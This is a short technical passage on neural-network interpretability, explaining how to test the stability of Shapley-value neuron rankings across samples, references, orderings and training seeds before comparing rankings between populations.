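It makes sense to compare rankings across populations, such as photographs of cats and photographs of cars, only after comparing rankings from separate samples of the same population. If two rankings from separate samples of cats share 90 of their top 100 neurons, and a ranking for cats shares 40 with one for cars, most of the difference reflects how the network processes cats and cars. If the two cat rankings share only 45, the comparison with cars reveals very little about how the network processes them differently.

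For local payoffs in a single-layer game, checking whether neuron rankings are stable across explained examples, references and random orders takes little extra computation. Because Shapley values are additive, the analyst can store each neuron's contribution for every combination of example, reference and order, then average different subsets. Checking stability across training seeds takes much more computation, since each new seed requires training another network and computing a full set of Shapley values. This is worth doing to support a claim about what networks of this kind usually learn, but is unnecessary for a claim about one network.
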